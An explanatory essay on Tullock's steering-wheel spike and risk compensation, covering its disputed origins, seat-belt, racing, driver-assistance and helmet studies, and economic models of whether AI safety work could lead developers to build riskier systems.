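# Tullock's Spike and Risk Compensation, from Car Safety to AI

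## The steering-wheel spike: where it came from and what it shows

Tullock's spike is a thought experiment about car safety in which a dagger or spike is mounted at the centre of a steering wheel, pointing at the driver, so that even a moderate crash would be deadly. Most people who repeat it credit Gordon Tullock (1922–2014), an American economist who helped found public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to politics. Tullock suggested that a government serious about reducing road deaths should require the dagger instead of the seat belt, because drivers who faced it would take great care not to crash.

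Economists use the spike to explain risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer and less when it becomes more dangerous. When the added safety comes from regulation, they often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, whose 1975 study of American car safety rules made the idea famous. Writers have since applied the argument well beyond cars, and recently to companies that build AI systems. Whether behaviour changes at all is a separate question from how much of the safety gain the change cancels, but the spike is so vivid that people often think it settles both.

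### Origins of the quip

The most detailed account comes from Richard McKenzie, Tullock's student and later co-author, in Econlib's memorial essay *Gordon Tullock*. As a graduate student at Virginia Tech in the early 1970s, McKenzie heard several faculty members discuss whether the government should regulate car interiors. They were going over the standard arguments for seat belts, collapsible steering columns, padded dashboards and airbags when Tullock came out of his office and told them they had it wrong. He argued that these features make accidents less harmful to drivers, so drivers would become more reckless and kill more pedestrians. A government that wanted fewer deaths, he said, should require a dagger on the steering wheel with its tip one inch from the driver's chest.

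One of the economists answered that a driver with a dagger at his chest who was about to hit a pedestrian would accelerate instead of braking, so that the car would hardly jolt on impact, and that more pedestrians would therefore die. According to McKenzie, Tullock then narrowed his claim, saying his point was that one should expect safer cars to bring more pedestrian deaths.

The objection is a good one, because a blade an inch away would make every sudden stop dangerous, including emergency braking that would have prevented a collision. Tullock's design changed later, though nobody records whether this was the reason. The economist Michael Munger, who discussed it with him in the 1990s, reports in Reason's *The Joyful Contrarianism of Gordon Tullock* that by then the dagger stayed hidden and shot out with explosive force in an accident, like an airbag. That version would at least let a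 driver survive hard braking. Munger's retelling in FEE's *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017) also replaces the airbag with a dagger, six inches long.

McKenzie, writing after Tullock's death and some four decades after the event, concedes that the anecdote has many "fathers" and is only fairly confident that it began with Tullock that day. Warren Coats, an economist who joined the University of Virginia in 1970, instead places the remark at Henry Manne's apartment, where a group from Washington and Virginia was discussing Peltzman's article. David Henderson, who published Coats's reminiscence at Econlib, was glad to learn that the proposal came after Peltzman's work. McKenzie's dating suggests that it may have come before, since the article appeared in 1975, although Peltzman had presented his results at a workshop earlier. Both memories can be right, because Tullock likely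 made the remark more than once.

Some attribute the spike to Armen Alchian, an economist at UCLA. Steven Landsburg credits him in *The Armchair Economist* (1993), a popular introduction to economics, according to commenters on Perfect Substitute's *Incentives Matter* (2007), a blog post that asked for attributions. One commenter had asked two other economists, Russ Sobel and Peter Leeson, and both immediately answered Tullock. Klein (2010), in *The Reverse Peltzman Effect*, wrote of "Alchian's (or Tullock's) spear". Managerial Econ's *The Peltzman Spike* (2021) instead names Walter Oi, who is said to have proposed the spike at a presentation of Peltzman's findings.

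Tullock has the best claim to the idea of the spike, because McKenzie, Coats and Munger all report hearing it from him. But all three are recalling conversations, and none cites anything Tullock wrote about it. Alchian may well have thought of it independently.

### Why protection can lead to more crashes

In this reasoning, a driver who goes faster, follows more closely or is less attentive gains time, ease or perhaps some fun, but he also raises his expected harm, which is the chance of a crash multiplied by the harm he would suffer in one. He speeds up until a little more speed is no longer worth the added expected harm. A seat belt leaves the benefits of speed unchanged but probably makes each crash less harmful to him, so his old speed is now more cautious than he wants. Some drivers therefore go faster and accept a higher chance of crashing.

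Landsburg describes this as a matter of prices in his first chapter, "The Power of Incentives", which appears on the bookseller Valore's page. People don't want crashes, but they do want speed and recklessness, and choosing more of those means choosing a higher chance of crashing. A padded dashboard lowers the price of a crash by reducing the harm to the driver, so drivers crash more often. They also survive more of their crashes, and Landsburg adds that only data can show which effect on deaths is larger.

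Henderson makes a similar point in another Econlib post, using the law of demand. When the price of something falls, people buy more of it, but they spend more on it in total only if demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity grows by a larger proportion than the price shrinks. Deaths correspond to total spending, since they equal the number of crashes times the chance of death in each. Henderson also objects to treating the extra speed as pure loss. A driver who uses part of the seat belt's protection to drive faster saves time, and a count of deaths leaves out that benefit.

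Munger points out that even if only some people drive more aggressively, injuries will fall by less than regulators expect, and that careful drivers are still at risk because the aggressive ones may hit them.

The offset is the share of a measure's expected safety gain that people cancel by changing their behaviour. It is partial below 100%, full at 100% and more than full above that. The economic argument gives a reason to expect some offset, but not one of any particular size. Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, proposed a much stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982. It holds that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they are back at the target, so the offset is always full. The driver in Landsburg's account has no such target. He now has to give up less to be safe, and he may keep most of the added safety. Evidence that seat belts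 save lives on balance therefore counts against risk homeostasis but not against risk compensation.

External risk is harm that falls on people other than the one who chooses how much risk to take. A driver's seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, but they are exposed to any extra crashes it encourages. In the story about Oi, the case for the spike rests entirely on this risk. Economists usually try to reduce such harm by deterring the behaviour that causes it, and a seat belt weakens that deterrent by making crashes less dangerous for the driver.

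### A worked example

An imaginary town has 1,000 crashes a year. One crash in ten kills a car occupant (100 deaths), and one in fifty kills a pedestrian (20 deaths). The town then requires a device that halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash. If nobody drives differently, occupant deaths fall to 50.

Suppose instead that drivers relax a little and crashes rise by 20%, to 1,200. Occupant deaths then fall by 40%, to 60, rather than by the 50% the engineers expected. The change in behaviour has offset 20% of the device's expected benefit, or 10 of the 50 lives it should have saved. Pedestrian deaths rise by 20%, from 20 to 24.

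| Situation | Crashes | Occupant deaths | Offset | Pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 1,000 | 100 | – | 20 |
| Device, same driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0% | 20 |
| Device, crashes up 20% | 1,200 | 60 | 20% | 24 |
| Device, crashes doubled | 2,000 | 100 | 100% | 40 |
| Device, crashes up 120% | 2,200 | 110 | 120% | 44 |

The offset matches the rise in crashes only because this device halves the risk. In general, if a device cuts the chance of death per crash by a share *s*, and crashes rise by a share *g*, occupant deaths fall by *s* − *g*(1 − *s*) instead of by *s*. The offset is the lost part divided by the expected gain:

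offset = *g*(1 − *s*) / *s*

Riskier driving can cancel the benefit of a weak safety device much more easily than that of a strong one. If a device cuts the risk of harm in a crash by 10%, a rise in crashes of about 11% cancels the benefit. If it cuts that risk by 90%, crashes would have to increase tenfold.

Occupants and pedestrians also reach their break-even points at different times. Pedestrians in the town are worse off from the first additional crash. Counting both groups, total deaths return to the old figure of 120 once crashes have risen by about 71%, at which point the occupants are still safer than they were before. (The example assumes that the added crashes are no more violent than the old ones. If drivers are going faster, that is too generous to the device.)

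By the same arithmetic, the spike would save drivers' lives only if they responded more strongly than Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis implies. Suppose the dagger made every crash in the town fatal to an occupant. Crashes would then have to fall from 1,000 to below 100 before it saved any occupants. Under Wilde's theory, drivers with a fixed target level of risk would cut crashes to exactly 100 and die at the same rate as before. If only one crash in a hundred had been fatal to begin with, crashes would have to fall by more than 99%.

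The dagger makes crashes deadlier for drivers but not for pedestrians, so pedestrians benefit from any fall in crashes, as long as drivers still brake. The narrower claim about pedestrians, which Tullock fell back on in the foyer, therefore requires a much smaller change in driving than the claim that the dagger makes drivers safer.

### From a dagger to a seat belt

Mandatory daggers might not bring road deaths to near zero, though a former colleague of Tullock's calls him "indisputably correct" that they would (Cafe Hayek, *Busting Popular Economic Myths*, 2018). Careful driving can't prevent every crash that begins with ice, a burst tyre or a heart attack. People would also tamper with the device. *The Tullock Spike* (Alex, 2017) quotes the economist Sanford Ikeda's objection that some drivers would replace the steel dagger with a rubber one, perhaps from a black market in fakes, and drive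 as recklessly as before, while law-abiding drivers still had real daggers aimed at them. There might be fewer accidents but more deaths. Ikeda's scenario depends on external risk, because drivers with rubber daggers would be running into drivers with steel ones.

The spike does show that people drive differently if the danger is great enough. Hardly anyone who imagines it imagines driving as usual. That is enough to answer a forecast of the lives a safety device will save that assumes everyone will drive exactly as before. But the spike is an extreme case, because its effect is enormous, it is in plain view, and the driver can't forget about it. None of this is true of a padded dashboard, so the response to the spike is poor evidence of how much drivers respond to padding.

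Landsburg's argument to doubters does not address this gap. In an interview, *The Armchair Economist talks about seatbelts, popcorn at the movies* (Kaul, 2012), he said that people who won't believe that safer cars make drivers careless will readily believe that more dangerous cars make them careful, and that these are the same proposition. He then asked the reader to picture a car without seat belts, then a car without doors, and finally one with a spear on the wheel. The two propositions do agree on the direction of the effect, but each change in the series is larger and more visible than the one before, and the last ones are the most persuasive.

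Henderson's own example is closer to ordinary driving. On a family trip in the early 1990s, he was driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his daughter, then about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. Her parents agreed, on condition that he drive less intensely. He slowed to 55 and watched the road even more closely than usual. This is risk compensation for a modest change, and many of his students recognised themselves in it. But the parents had discussed the risk just before it arose, and the danger was to their child, whereas a driver who buys a car with a better windshield may never think about the windshield again.

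The visibility of a danger may matter as much as its size. Cars once had rigid steering columns, which, as Jalopnik's *There's Actually A Name For A Steering Wheel With A Big Spike* observes, were in effect hollow pikes aimed at the driver's chest, though nobody could tell by looking. So drivers had a version of Tullock's spike for decades, but it didn't frighten them. In the 1960s, American regulators required energy-absorbing columns. These removed the danger, and it's hard to see why a driver who had never noticed it would become reckless once it was gone. Some drivers might have become less careful because they had read about the new columns or felt that newer cars were safer, but we can't learn how many from the thought experiment.

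People can believe in the effect without opposing protection. Sun's *Change Airbags to Axes to Save Lives* offered an axe version as satire, and a note on the post relays a report that the economist Mike Mussa used the spike to dismiss worries about moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Presumably his point was that nobody wants the spike, so making people less careful is a weak reason to withhold protection. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016), Peltzman says it is ridiculous to think he opposes seat belts. He says his critics accept the basic theory of an offsetting response, and the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

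## What studies of drivers, racers and cyclists found

Peltzman's original estimate of the offset was about 100%. Most later estimates for ordinary drivers are much lower, and some researchers found no offset distinguishable from zero. Racing drivers do seem to take more risks as their cars get safer. A laboratory experiment suggests that cyclists also take more risks when they are better protected, but most studies of actual riding point against this.

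### American car safety rules

According to Econlib, the US government made carmakers fit safety devices in the mid to late 1960s, including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Those studies assumed that people would drive the safer cars exactly as they had driven the old ones.

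To check the figure, Peltzman fitted equations that related the death rate to economic and other variables, and used them to project what the rate would have been without the rules. The actual rate was no lower than the projected one. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), a chapter in a book on the UCLA school of economics, opens with the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

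For changes in driving alone to cancel devices that cut deaths by a sixth, crashes would have had to rise by about 20%. But Peltzman's abstract, reprinted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, gives two reasons for the missing benefit. Drivers responded to the devices, and people would have wanted safer cars even without regulation. If buyers would have chosen a padded dashboard anyway, a rule requiring one saves nobody, even if everyone drives as before. His "virtually complete" offset therefore includes more than risk compensation.

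The pattern of deaths is better evidence that driving changed. Over time, the rules appeared to save some occupants' lives, while more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Peltzman did not find this pattern when he compared places instead of years. In a longer version for the American Enterprise Institute, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he made the weaker claim that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

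Drivers can fully offset a safety improvement without having Wilde's fixed target level of risk. LibreTexts gives a model in which a driver enjoys "driving intensity", Peltzman's term for things such as speed and thrills, and dislikes the risk of an accident. If *x* is the risk, *y* the intensity and *S* the safety of the car, then *y* = *Sx*, and the driver chooses *x* to maximize (1 − *x*)*y*. Substituting gives *Sx*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = ½ whatever the value of *S*. Someone whose car becomes twice as safe therefore drives twice as intensively and has just as many accidents. The safer car gives him more intensity for each unit of risk, which tempts him to take more risk, but it also lets him enjoy more intensity than before while taking less risk, and these two effects cancel. They wouldn't cancel if his preferences were slightly different, so the model shows that a full offset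 is possible, not that it is likely.

Critics soon challenged Peltzman's statistics. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), H. C. Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them unstable, which he thought made them useless for prediction. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers didn't match their accidents. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson objected that Peltzman had grouped different kinds of deaths together. Motorcyclists, for example, were counted as people outside cars, but their deaths can rise because more people ride motorcycles, even if nobody drives a car differently. After adjusting the model for this and dropping some of the proxy measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths, and he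 saw no evidence of riskier driving.

Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

So researchers using broadly similar methods found everything from a full offset to no offset. The underlying problem is that the whole country got the rules at about the same time, so the effects of other changes in those years can be mistaken for effects of the rules. In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Peltzman later called his own study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it.

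### Seat-belt laws

State seat-belt laws allow a better test, because the states passed them at different times. New York's law came first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by 1997. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared the states from 1983 to 1997, using surveys in which observers at intersections counted how many people wore belts.

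Simply comparing belt use with deaths is misleading, because people may be more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's simplest regressions, places with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, a pattern some earlier researchers had taken as evidence of risk compensation. Cohen and Einav then looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They found that a 10% rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3%. It had no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who would be in more danger if belted drivers became careless.

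Although the result was not significant, the margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 2% in deaths outside cars for the same 10% rise in belt use. Roughly 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year at the time. Even with a 2% rise, the extra belt use would have caused about 100 more deaths outside cars while saving more than 450 lives inside them.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated the results and extended the data to 2019. It found that occupant deaths fell by 5 to 9% under laws with primary enforcement, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Weaker laws had smaller and less certain effects. The main estimates again show no rise in deaths outside cars. A few alternative estimates do, mostly those that give populous states more weight, so some compensation remains possible.

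### Stock-car racing

It's hard to tell from national statistics how an individual driver reacts to a safer car. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series, where they could measure both safety and recklessness more directly. They found strong support for offsetting behaviour, with drivers racing more recklessly as the cars became safer.

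Racers have unusually good reasons to compensate. Taking a corner slightly faster may gain a racer a place and more prize money, while it would save a commuter only a few seconds. The racer also knows his car well and already drives close to the limit, where he can usually gain a little speed by taking a little more risk. He has no speed limit to obey and no pedestrians to worry about, so the danger of a crash is one of the few things holding him back, and protection reduces that danger.

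For the same reasons, NASCAR is a good setting for showing that risk compensation exists, but not for estimating how large it is in everyday driving.

### Airbags, antilock brakes and driver assistance

The strongest modern evidence for a full offset on public roads comes from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), who used data on individual drivers to study early airbags and antilock brakes. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) summarises the result: drivers' riskier behaviour appeared to offset the technical benefit of both. Maheshri and Winston now argue that research with such data generally can't separate the effect of a device from the kind of person who chooses it, and they make no exception for their 2006 study.

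Two of the same researchers got a very different result for newer technology. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied driver-assistance systems, which include automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot alerts. They used records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 and every accident that police reported there. Carmakers had introduced the systems at different times on different versions of the same model, so the researchers could compare nearly identical cars with and without them. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX got the systems in the 2015 model year, the middle version got them in 2018, and the cheapest did not get them during the period.

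| Type of accident | Change with driver assistance |
|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, all | 14% fewer |
| Multi-vehicle, all | 11% fewer |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | 32% fewer |
| Multi-vehicle, fatal | about 1% fewer, not significant |

The figures for fatal accidents are imprecise. The margin of error ranges from a fall of about 14% to a fall of about 46% for single-vehicle accidents, and from a 22% fall to a 28% rise for multi-vehicle accidents.

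These numbers already include the effects of any changes in how people drove. If some drivers began texting because the car would brake for them, the accidents they caused are in the data, and the systems still had a large net benefit. The offset was therefore below 100% for the kinds of accident that fell. Its exact size is unknown because these data don't show how much the systems would have reduced accidents if everyone had driven as before.

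Selection is the main worry. If careful people had switched to the better-equipped versions as soon as the systems arrived, the cars would look safer than they are. Maheshri and colleagues checked for this and found only small differences between most groups of buyers, and crash rates had followed similar trends before people bought the equipped cars. The data end in 2018, when the systems mostly gave warnings or intervened briefly. The same result may not hold for cars that steer themselves for long stretches, because they give drivers many more opportunities to stop paying attention.

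It isn't obvious why drivers would cancel the benefit of antilock brakes but not that of automatic emergency braking. The older result may be wrong. Or the reason may be that antilock brakes help a driver who chooses to go faster on a wet road, whereas emergency braking mostly helps one who has failed to notice something, so it is hard to plan on using it.

### Bicycle helmets

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. Participants were randomly assigned to wear the supposed eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, and nobody mentioned safety. They then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. The balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, and a player who hadn't yet banked the money lost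 it. Over 30 rounds, people in helmets averaged 40.4 presses on the balloons that didn't burst, against 31.1 for people in caps. The helmet group also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire.

A helmet can't protect anyone from losing pretend money, so this is not the kind of risk compensation that economists describe. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet made people think of protection, which made them bolder in general. But the bolder players probably weren't reckless. If every bursting point was equally likely and every press paid the same, the best strategy was to stop after 64 presses, and the helmet group came closer to that. The experiment was also small, and Gamble and Walker say it would need to be repeated in real settings.

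Experiments on actual bicycles gave different results. Fyhri and Phillips, whose work Gamble and Walker discuss, had people ride downhill with and without a helmet. Those who usually wore one rode more slowly without it, but those who usually didn't wear one didn't speed up when they put it on. That fits risk compensation only when habitual wearers go without a helmet, and mandatory helmets would mostly affect people who don't usually wear one. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) cites a systematic review by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, who found little or no support for the idea that helmeted cyclists take more risks and found that, if anything, they rode more carefully.

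Even if wearing a helmet considerably changed how people ride, it would still be worthwhile for the wearer. Büth and colleagues report two large meta-analyses in which helmets reduced the odds of a serious head injury in a crash by 60% and 69%. If those figures are roughly the reductions in risk, cyclists would need to crash about 2.5 to 3.2 times as often to cancel the benefit. Nobody has found an increase close to that size. However, these meta-analyses cover only people who had already crashed, so they can't show whether helmets lead to more crashes.

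### What crash tests and police records leave out

The same problem affects much of the research on cars. Road deaths depend on how often people crash and how often a crash kills. Maheshri and Winston point out that crash tests measure only the second, because engineers decide how fast the car will hit the wall. Police records cover real drivers, but only those who crashed, so they also miss any change in how often crashes happen. In the imaginary town, once crashes had risen by 20%, an analyst using only crash records would report that the device had cut occupant deaths by 50%, when the true figure was 40%.

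People also choose whether to wear a belt, and careful drivers are more likely to do so, which can make belts look more effective than they are. Putting cameras in volunteers' cars is only a partial solution, because the volunteers may be unusually careful and may drive differently when watched.

Comparing death rates across whole states, as Cohen and Einav did, gets around the missing crashes, though it can't reveal which drivers changed their behaviour. Maheshri and Winston argue that the gap between the methods shows how badly the other two mislead:

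| Method | Estimated fall in deaths | Whose deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crash tests | 25–69% | Belted people in a given crash |
| Police records | 42–64% | Belted people in recorded crashes |
| State death rates, after belt laws | 4–9% | People covered by a new law, belted or not |

They are right about the bias, but this comparison exaggerates it. A law can't cut deaths by 45% if it gets only one person in five to start wearing a belt. In Cohen and Einav's data, average belt use before the laws was about 31%, and primary enforcement raised it by about 22 percentage points. If a belt reduces the wearer's risk of death by 45% and nobody drives differently, occupant deaths should fall by 11 to 12%. Anderson and colleagues found a drop of 5 to 9%.

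If risk compensation explained that entire difference, the offset would be between a fifth and a little over half. It probably explains less. Cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and they were already less likely to die in a crash, so belting them saves fewer lives than belting average people would. The lack of a clear rise in pedestrian deaths also suggests a smaller offset.

### When to expect a larger offset

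People can hardly respond to protection they don't notice. Gamble and Walker quote the safety researcher James Hedlund's version of this rule: "If I don't know it's there, I won't compensate for a safety measure". They present their experiment as a challenge to the rule, since nobody had told the participants that they were wearing safety equipment. But the participants knew they were wearing helmets. An energy-absorbing steering column is a much better example of what Hedlund had in mind.

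The reward for taking risks should also matter, which may be why the evidence of compensation is clearer among racers than among ordinary drivers. A safety device should encourage more risk-taking when speed wins prizes or keeps competitors from passing than when it saves a minute on the way home.

The evidence is weaker for the expectation that the offset grows as people learn what risks a device lets them take. When Anderson and colleagues followed states after they adopted primary enforcement, the fall in occupant deaths grew from about 4% in the first year to about 8% after four or more years. Driver-assistance systems also did better in later model years than in the first, perhaps because carmakers improved them or because drivers learned to use them well. Over time, drivers may learn to get more safety out of a device as well as to take more risks because of it.

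## Three arguments that safer AI could mean more danger

Safety work here means research or engineering that lowers the chance of disaster from an AI system of a given capability and breadth of use. An AI developer may gain a great deal from a slightly more capable system, as a racing driver may from going slightly faster. If fear of disaster is holding the developer back, safety work could encourage it to build something more dangerous. Economists and political scientists have modelled this for a single developer and for several that compete. Three philosophers have argued that safety work can make a disaster worse even if developers don't change their behaviour in response to that work.

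### One developer

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell published a model in which one developer decides how far to push an AI system. *C* stands for how capable the system is and how widely the developer releases it. *S* stands for the safety work that other people have already done. The system either causes a catastrophe or it doesn't, and the probability of surviving is

*P* = e^(−*C*/*S*)

where e is about 2.718. *C* = 0 marks the most capable system that is certain not to cause a catastrophe. Beyond that point, more capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely.

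The developer's utility, a number for how much it values an outcome, is 0 after a catastrophe and *C* + *k* otherwise. The constant *k* is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. So the developer picks the *C* that maximizes

e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Raising *C* increases the second factor at the proportional rate 1/(*C* + *k*) and reduces the first at the proportional rate 1/*S*. The developer raises *C* until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is smaller than *k*, the developer stays at *C* = 0.) At *C* = *S* − *k*, the probability of survival is e^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)), which falls as *S* rises if *k* is positive.

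Take *k* = 1. With *S* = 2, the developer chooses *C* = 1 and the probability of survival is 0.61. Doubling the safety work to *S* = 4 would raise it to 0.78 if *C* stayed at 1. But a small increase in capability now lowers that probability by half as large a percentage, so the developer raises *C* until *C* + *k* has also doubled, from 2 to 4. This means tripling *C* from 1 to 3, which lowers the probability of survival to 0.47. The chance of catastrophe rises from 39% to 53% instead of falling to 22%.

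If *k* were 0, *C* would only double, and survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work anyone did. Safety work backfires only when the developer has something to lose, because a developer with more to lose is more cautious to begin with, and so there is more caution for the safety work to undo.

The model so far lets the developer gain without limit by raising *C*. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic, so he caps *C* at the level the developer would choose if safety were no concern. The cap in the table is 3.

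| *S* | *C* chosen | Survival if *C* stayed at 1 | Actual survival | Offset, compared with *S* = 2 | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | – | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 178% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 100% | 2.43 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 71% | 2.75 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 17% | 3.62 |

As safety improves, the probability of survival first falls and then rises. Once the developer reaches the cap on capability, it can no longer respond to safety improvements by increasing capability, so less of the safety gain is offset. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and fewer planes would crash. After flying became common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

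The developer ends up better off by its own measure in every row. It could always have left *C* unchanged and kept the added safety, so it raises *C* only when it prefers the result.

A more than full offset therefore requires two conditions. The developer must think life without AI is better than a catastrophe, so that *k* is above zero, and it must be showing strong restraint, building or releasing much less than it would if safety were no concern. Trammell's example of strong restraint is heroin, which kills fewer people than alcohol, largely because its danger keeps most people away. He expects that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and more would die.

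The result also depends on the formula for survival, which implies that doubling safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk, so more safety work makes added capability less risky. Real safety work may do more for modest systems than for extreme ones. Developers also need time to respond, and until they do, the added safety lowers risk. Trammell doesn't claim to know whether the effect is large for AI.

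### The dangerous valley

A lower chance of survival can be worth accepting if the benefits are large enough. If everyone shared the developer's preferences and got the same benefits, they would all welcome the move from *S* = 2 to *S* = 4. There is much more reason to worry when the developer gets most of the benefit and other people bear much of the risk.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the "dangerous valley" problem in work on alignment, which here means getting an AI system to act as its developer intended. A badly aligned system is too dangerous for even a selfish developer to release, and a very well aligned one is safe enough for everybody. At levels of alignment in between, releasing the system is worth the risk to the developer but not to society.

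Trammell's numbers produce such a valley if the public gains less than the developer. Suppose the public also has *k* = 1 but gets only a tenth of the developer's benefit from each unit of *C*. Its expected utility is 1.00 at *S* = 1, when the developer stays at *C* = 0. It falls to 0.67 at *S* = 2 and 0.61 at *S* = 4, then rises to 0.89 at *S* = 8 and 1.18 at *S* = 30. The public is worse off than at *S* = 1 until *S* passes about 11. A programme that stopped at *S* = 4 would have harmed the public, though it might also have been a necessary step towards *S* = 30.

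Guest and his co-authors point out that regulators and the public can also push a system into the valley if they object less to its release because it seems safer. A developer can also reach the valley before release, since a capable enough system may be dangerous during training. Guest and his co-authors still expect alignment work to be highly beneficial overall, provided that governments and funders guard against this and similar problems.

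### Competing developers

Competition gives developers another reason to trade safety gains for capability. In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled rivals who each choose a point on a curve showing the best performance available at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if nothing goes wrong, and is more likely to beat its rivals. Trager, Bova and colleagues introduced an interactive version, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022), by asking whether safety breakthroughs will always lead to safer systems.

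A breakthrough shifts the whole curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But systems that used to be too risky also become tolerable, and a developer that ignores them may lose to one that doesn't. According to Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool with Trager, the rivals can trade the entire safety gain for more performance.

Developers can't do so if they are already at a performance boundary, where further performance is too expensive to be worth having. This boundary works like the cap in Trammell's model. Safety work always reduces risk when developers are at the boundary, and those who care little about safety are most likely to be there. Among more careful developers, small breakthroughs may not improve total safety, which rises only after a breakthrough large enough to bring them to the boundary.

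Competition between rivals can more than cancel the safety gain and raise total risk, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses one particular formula for who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions "quite restrictive" and thinks the result is very unlikely to apply in practice. Trammell's formula also makes safety work useful at every level of capability, so part of this caveat applies to his result.

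In the model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, better safety research leads companies to move faster, which cancels part of the gain in safety. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses half its computing power to make its systems more capable and 5% for safety. They finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan assumes from a published scenario. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same pace, the chance would fall to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, the faster pace cancels 26 to 34% of the gain.

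The offset is probably this small because Gan's companies are already moving almost as fast as they can. Even if they devoted nothing to customers and put 95% of their computing power into capability research, they would finish in 14.6 months instead of 18. A shared speed limit set in the companies' joint interest would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. So in this model the race does far more damage than the companies' response to safety work.

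Safety work can even slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster threatens only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. In the simplest version it then strikes at a constant rate *λ*. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can't sustain a safe pace if

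*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

and racing regardless of the danger stops being an equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) if

*λ* > (1 − *g*)*α*

Between the two limits, either racing or pacing can last.

Let *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *λ* = 0.45. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the firms race. If it advances at 0.8 of top speed, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so the firms can keep to the safe pace and racing is no longer stable. They lose less by being patient because firms that stay level with safety knowledge now grow almost as fast as firms that race. But if safety work made it less dangerous to be ahead, cutting *λ* to 0.15, the firms would go back to racing. This would be Tullock's spike in reverse, with firms becoming less careful because the danger had been reduced.

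### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would help her get higher but wouldn't save her from falling in the end. At four feet she would break a few bones, and from higher up she might die, so it is kinder to refuse. They argue that safety work on AI is like the chalk, given three premises:

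1. AI will certainly cause a serious failure at some point. They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety work raises the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.

If we shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse, it follows that we shouldn't do safety work.

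The argument holds even if nobody takes more risk. Suppose AI doubles in power every year on a fixed schedule, and the harm from a failure grows in proportion. If safety work delays the first failure from year three to year five, that failure does four times as much harm. This isn't risk compensation, so evidence that developers ignore safety work when they decide what to build would not refute the argument.

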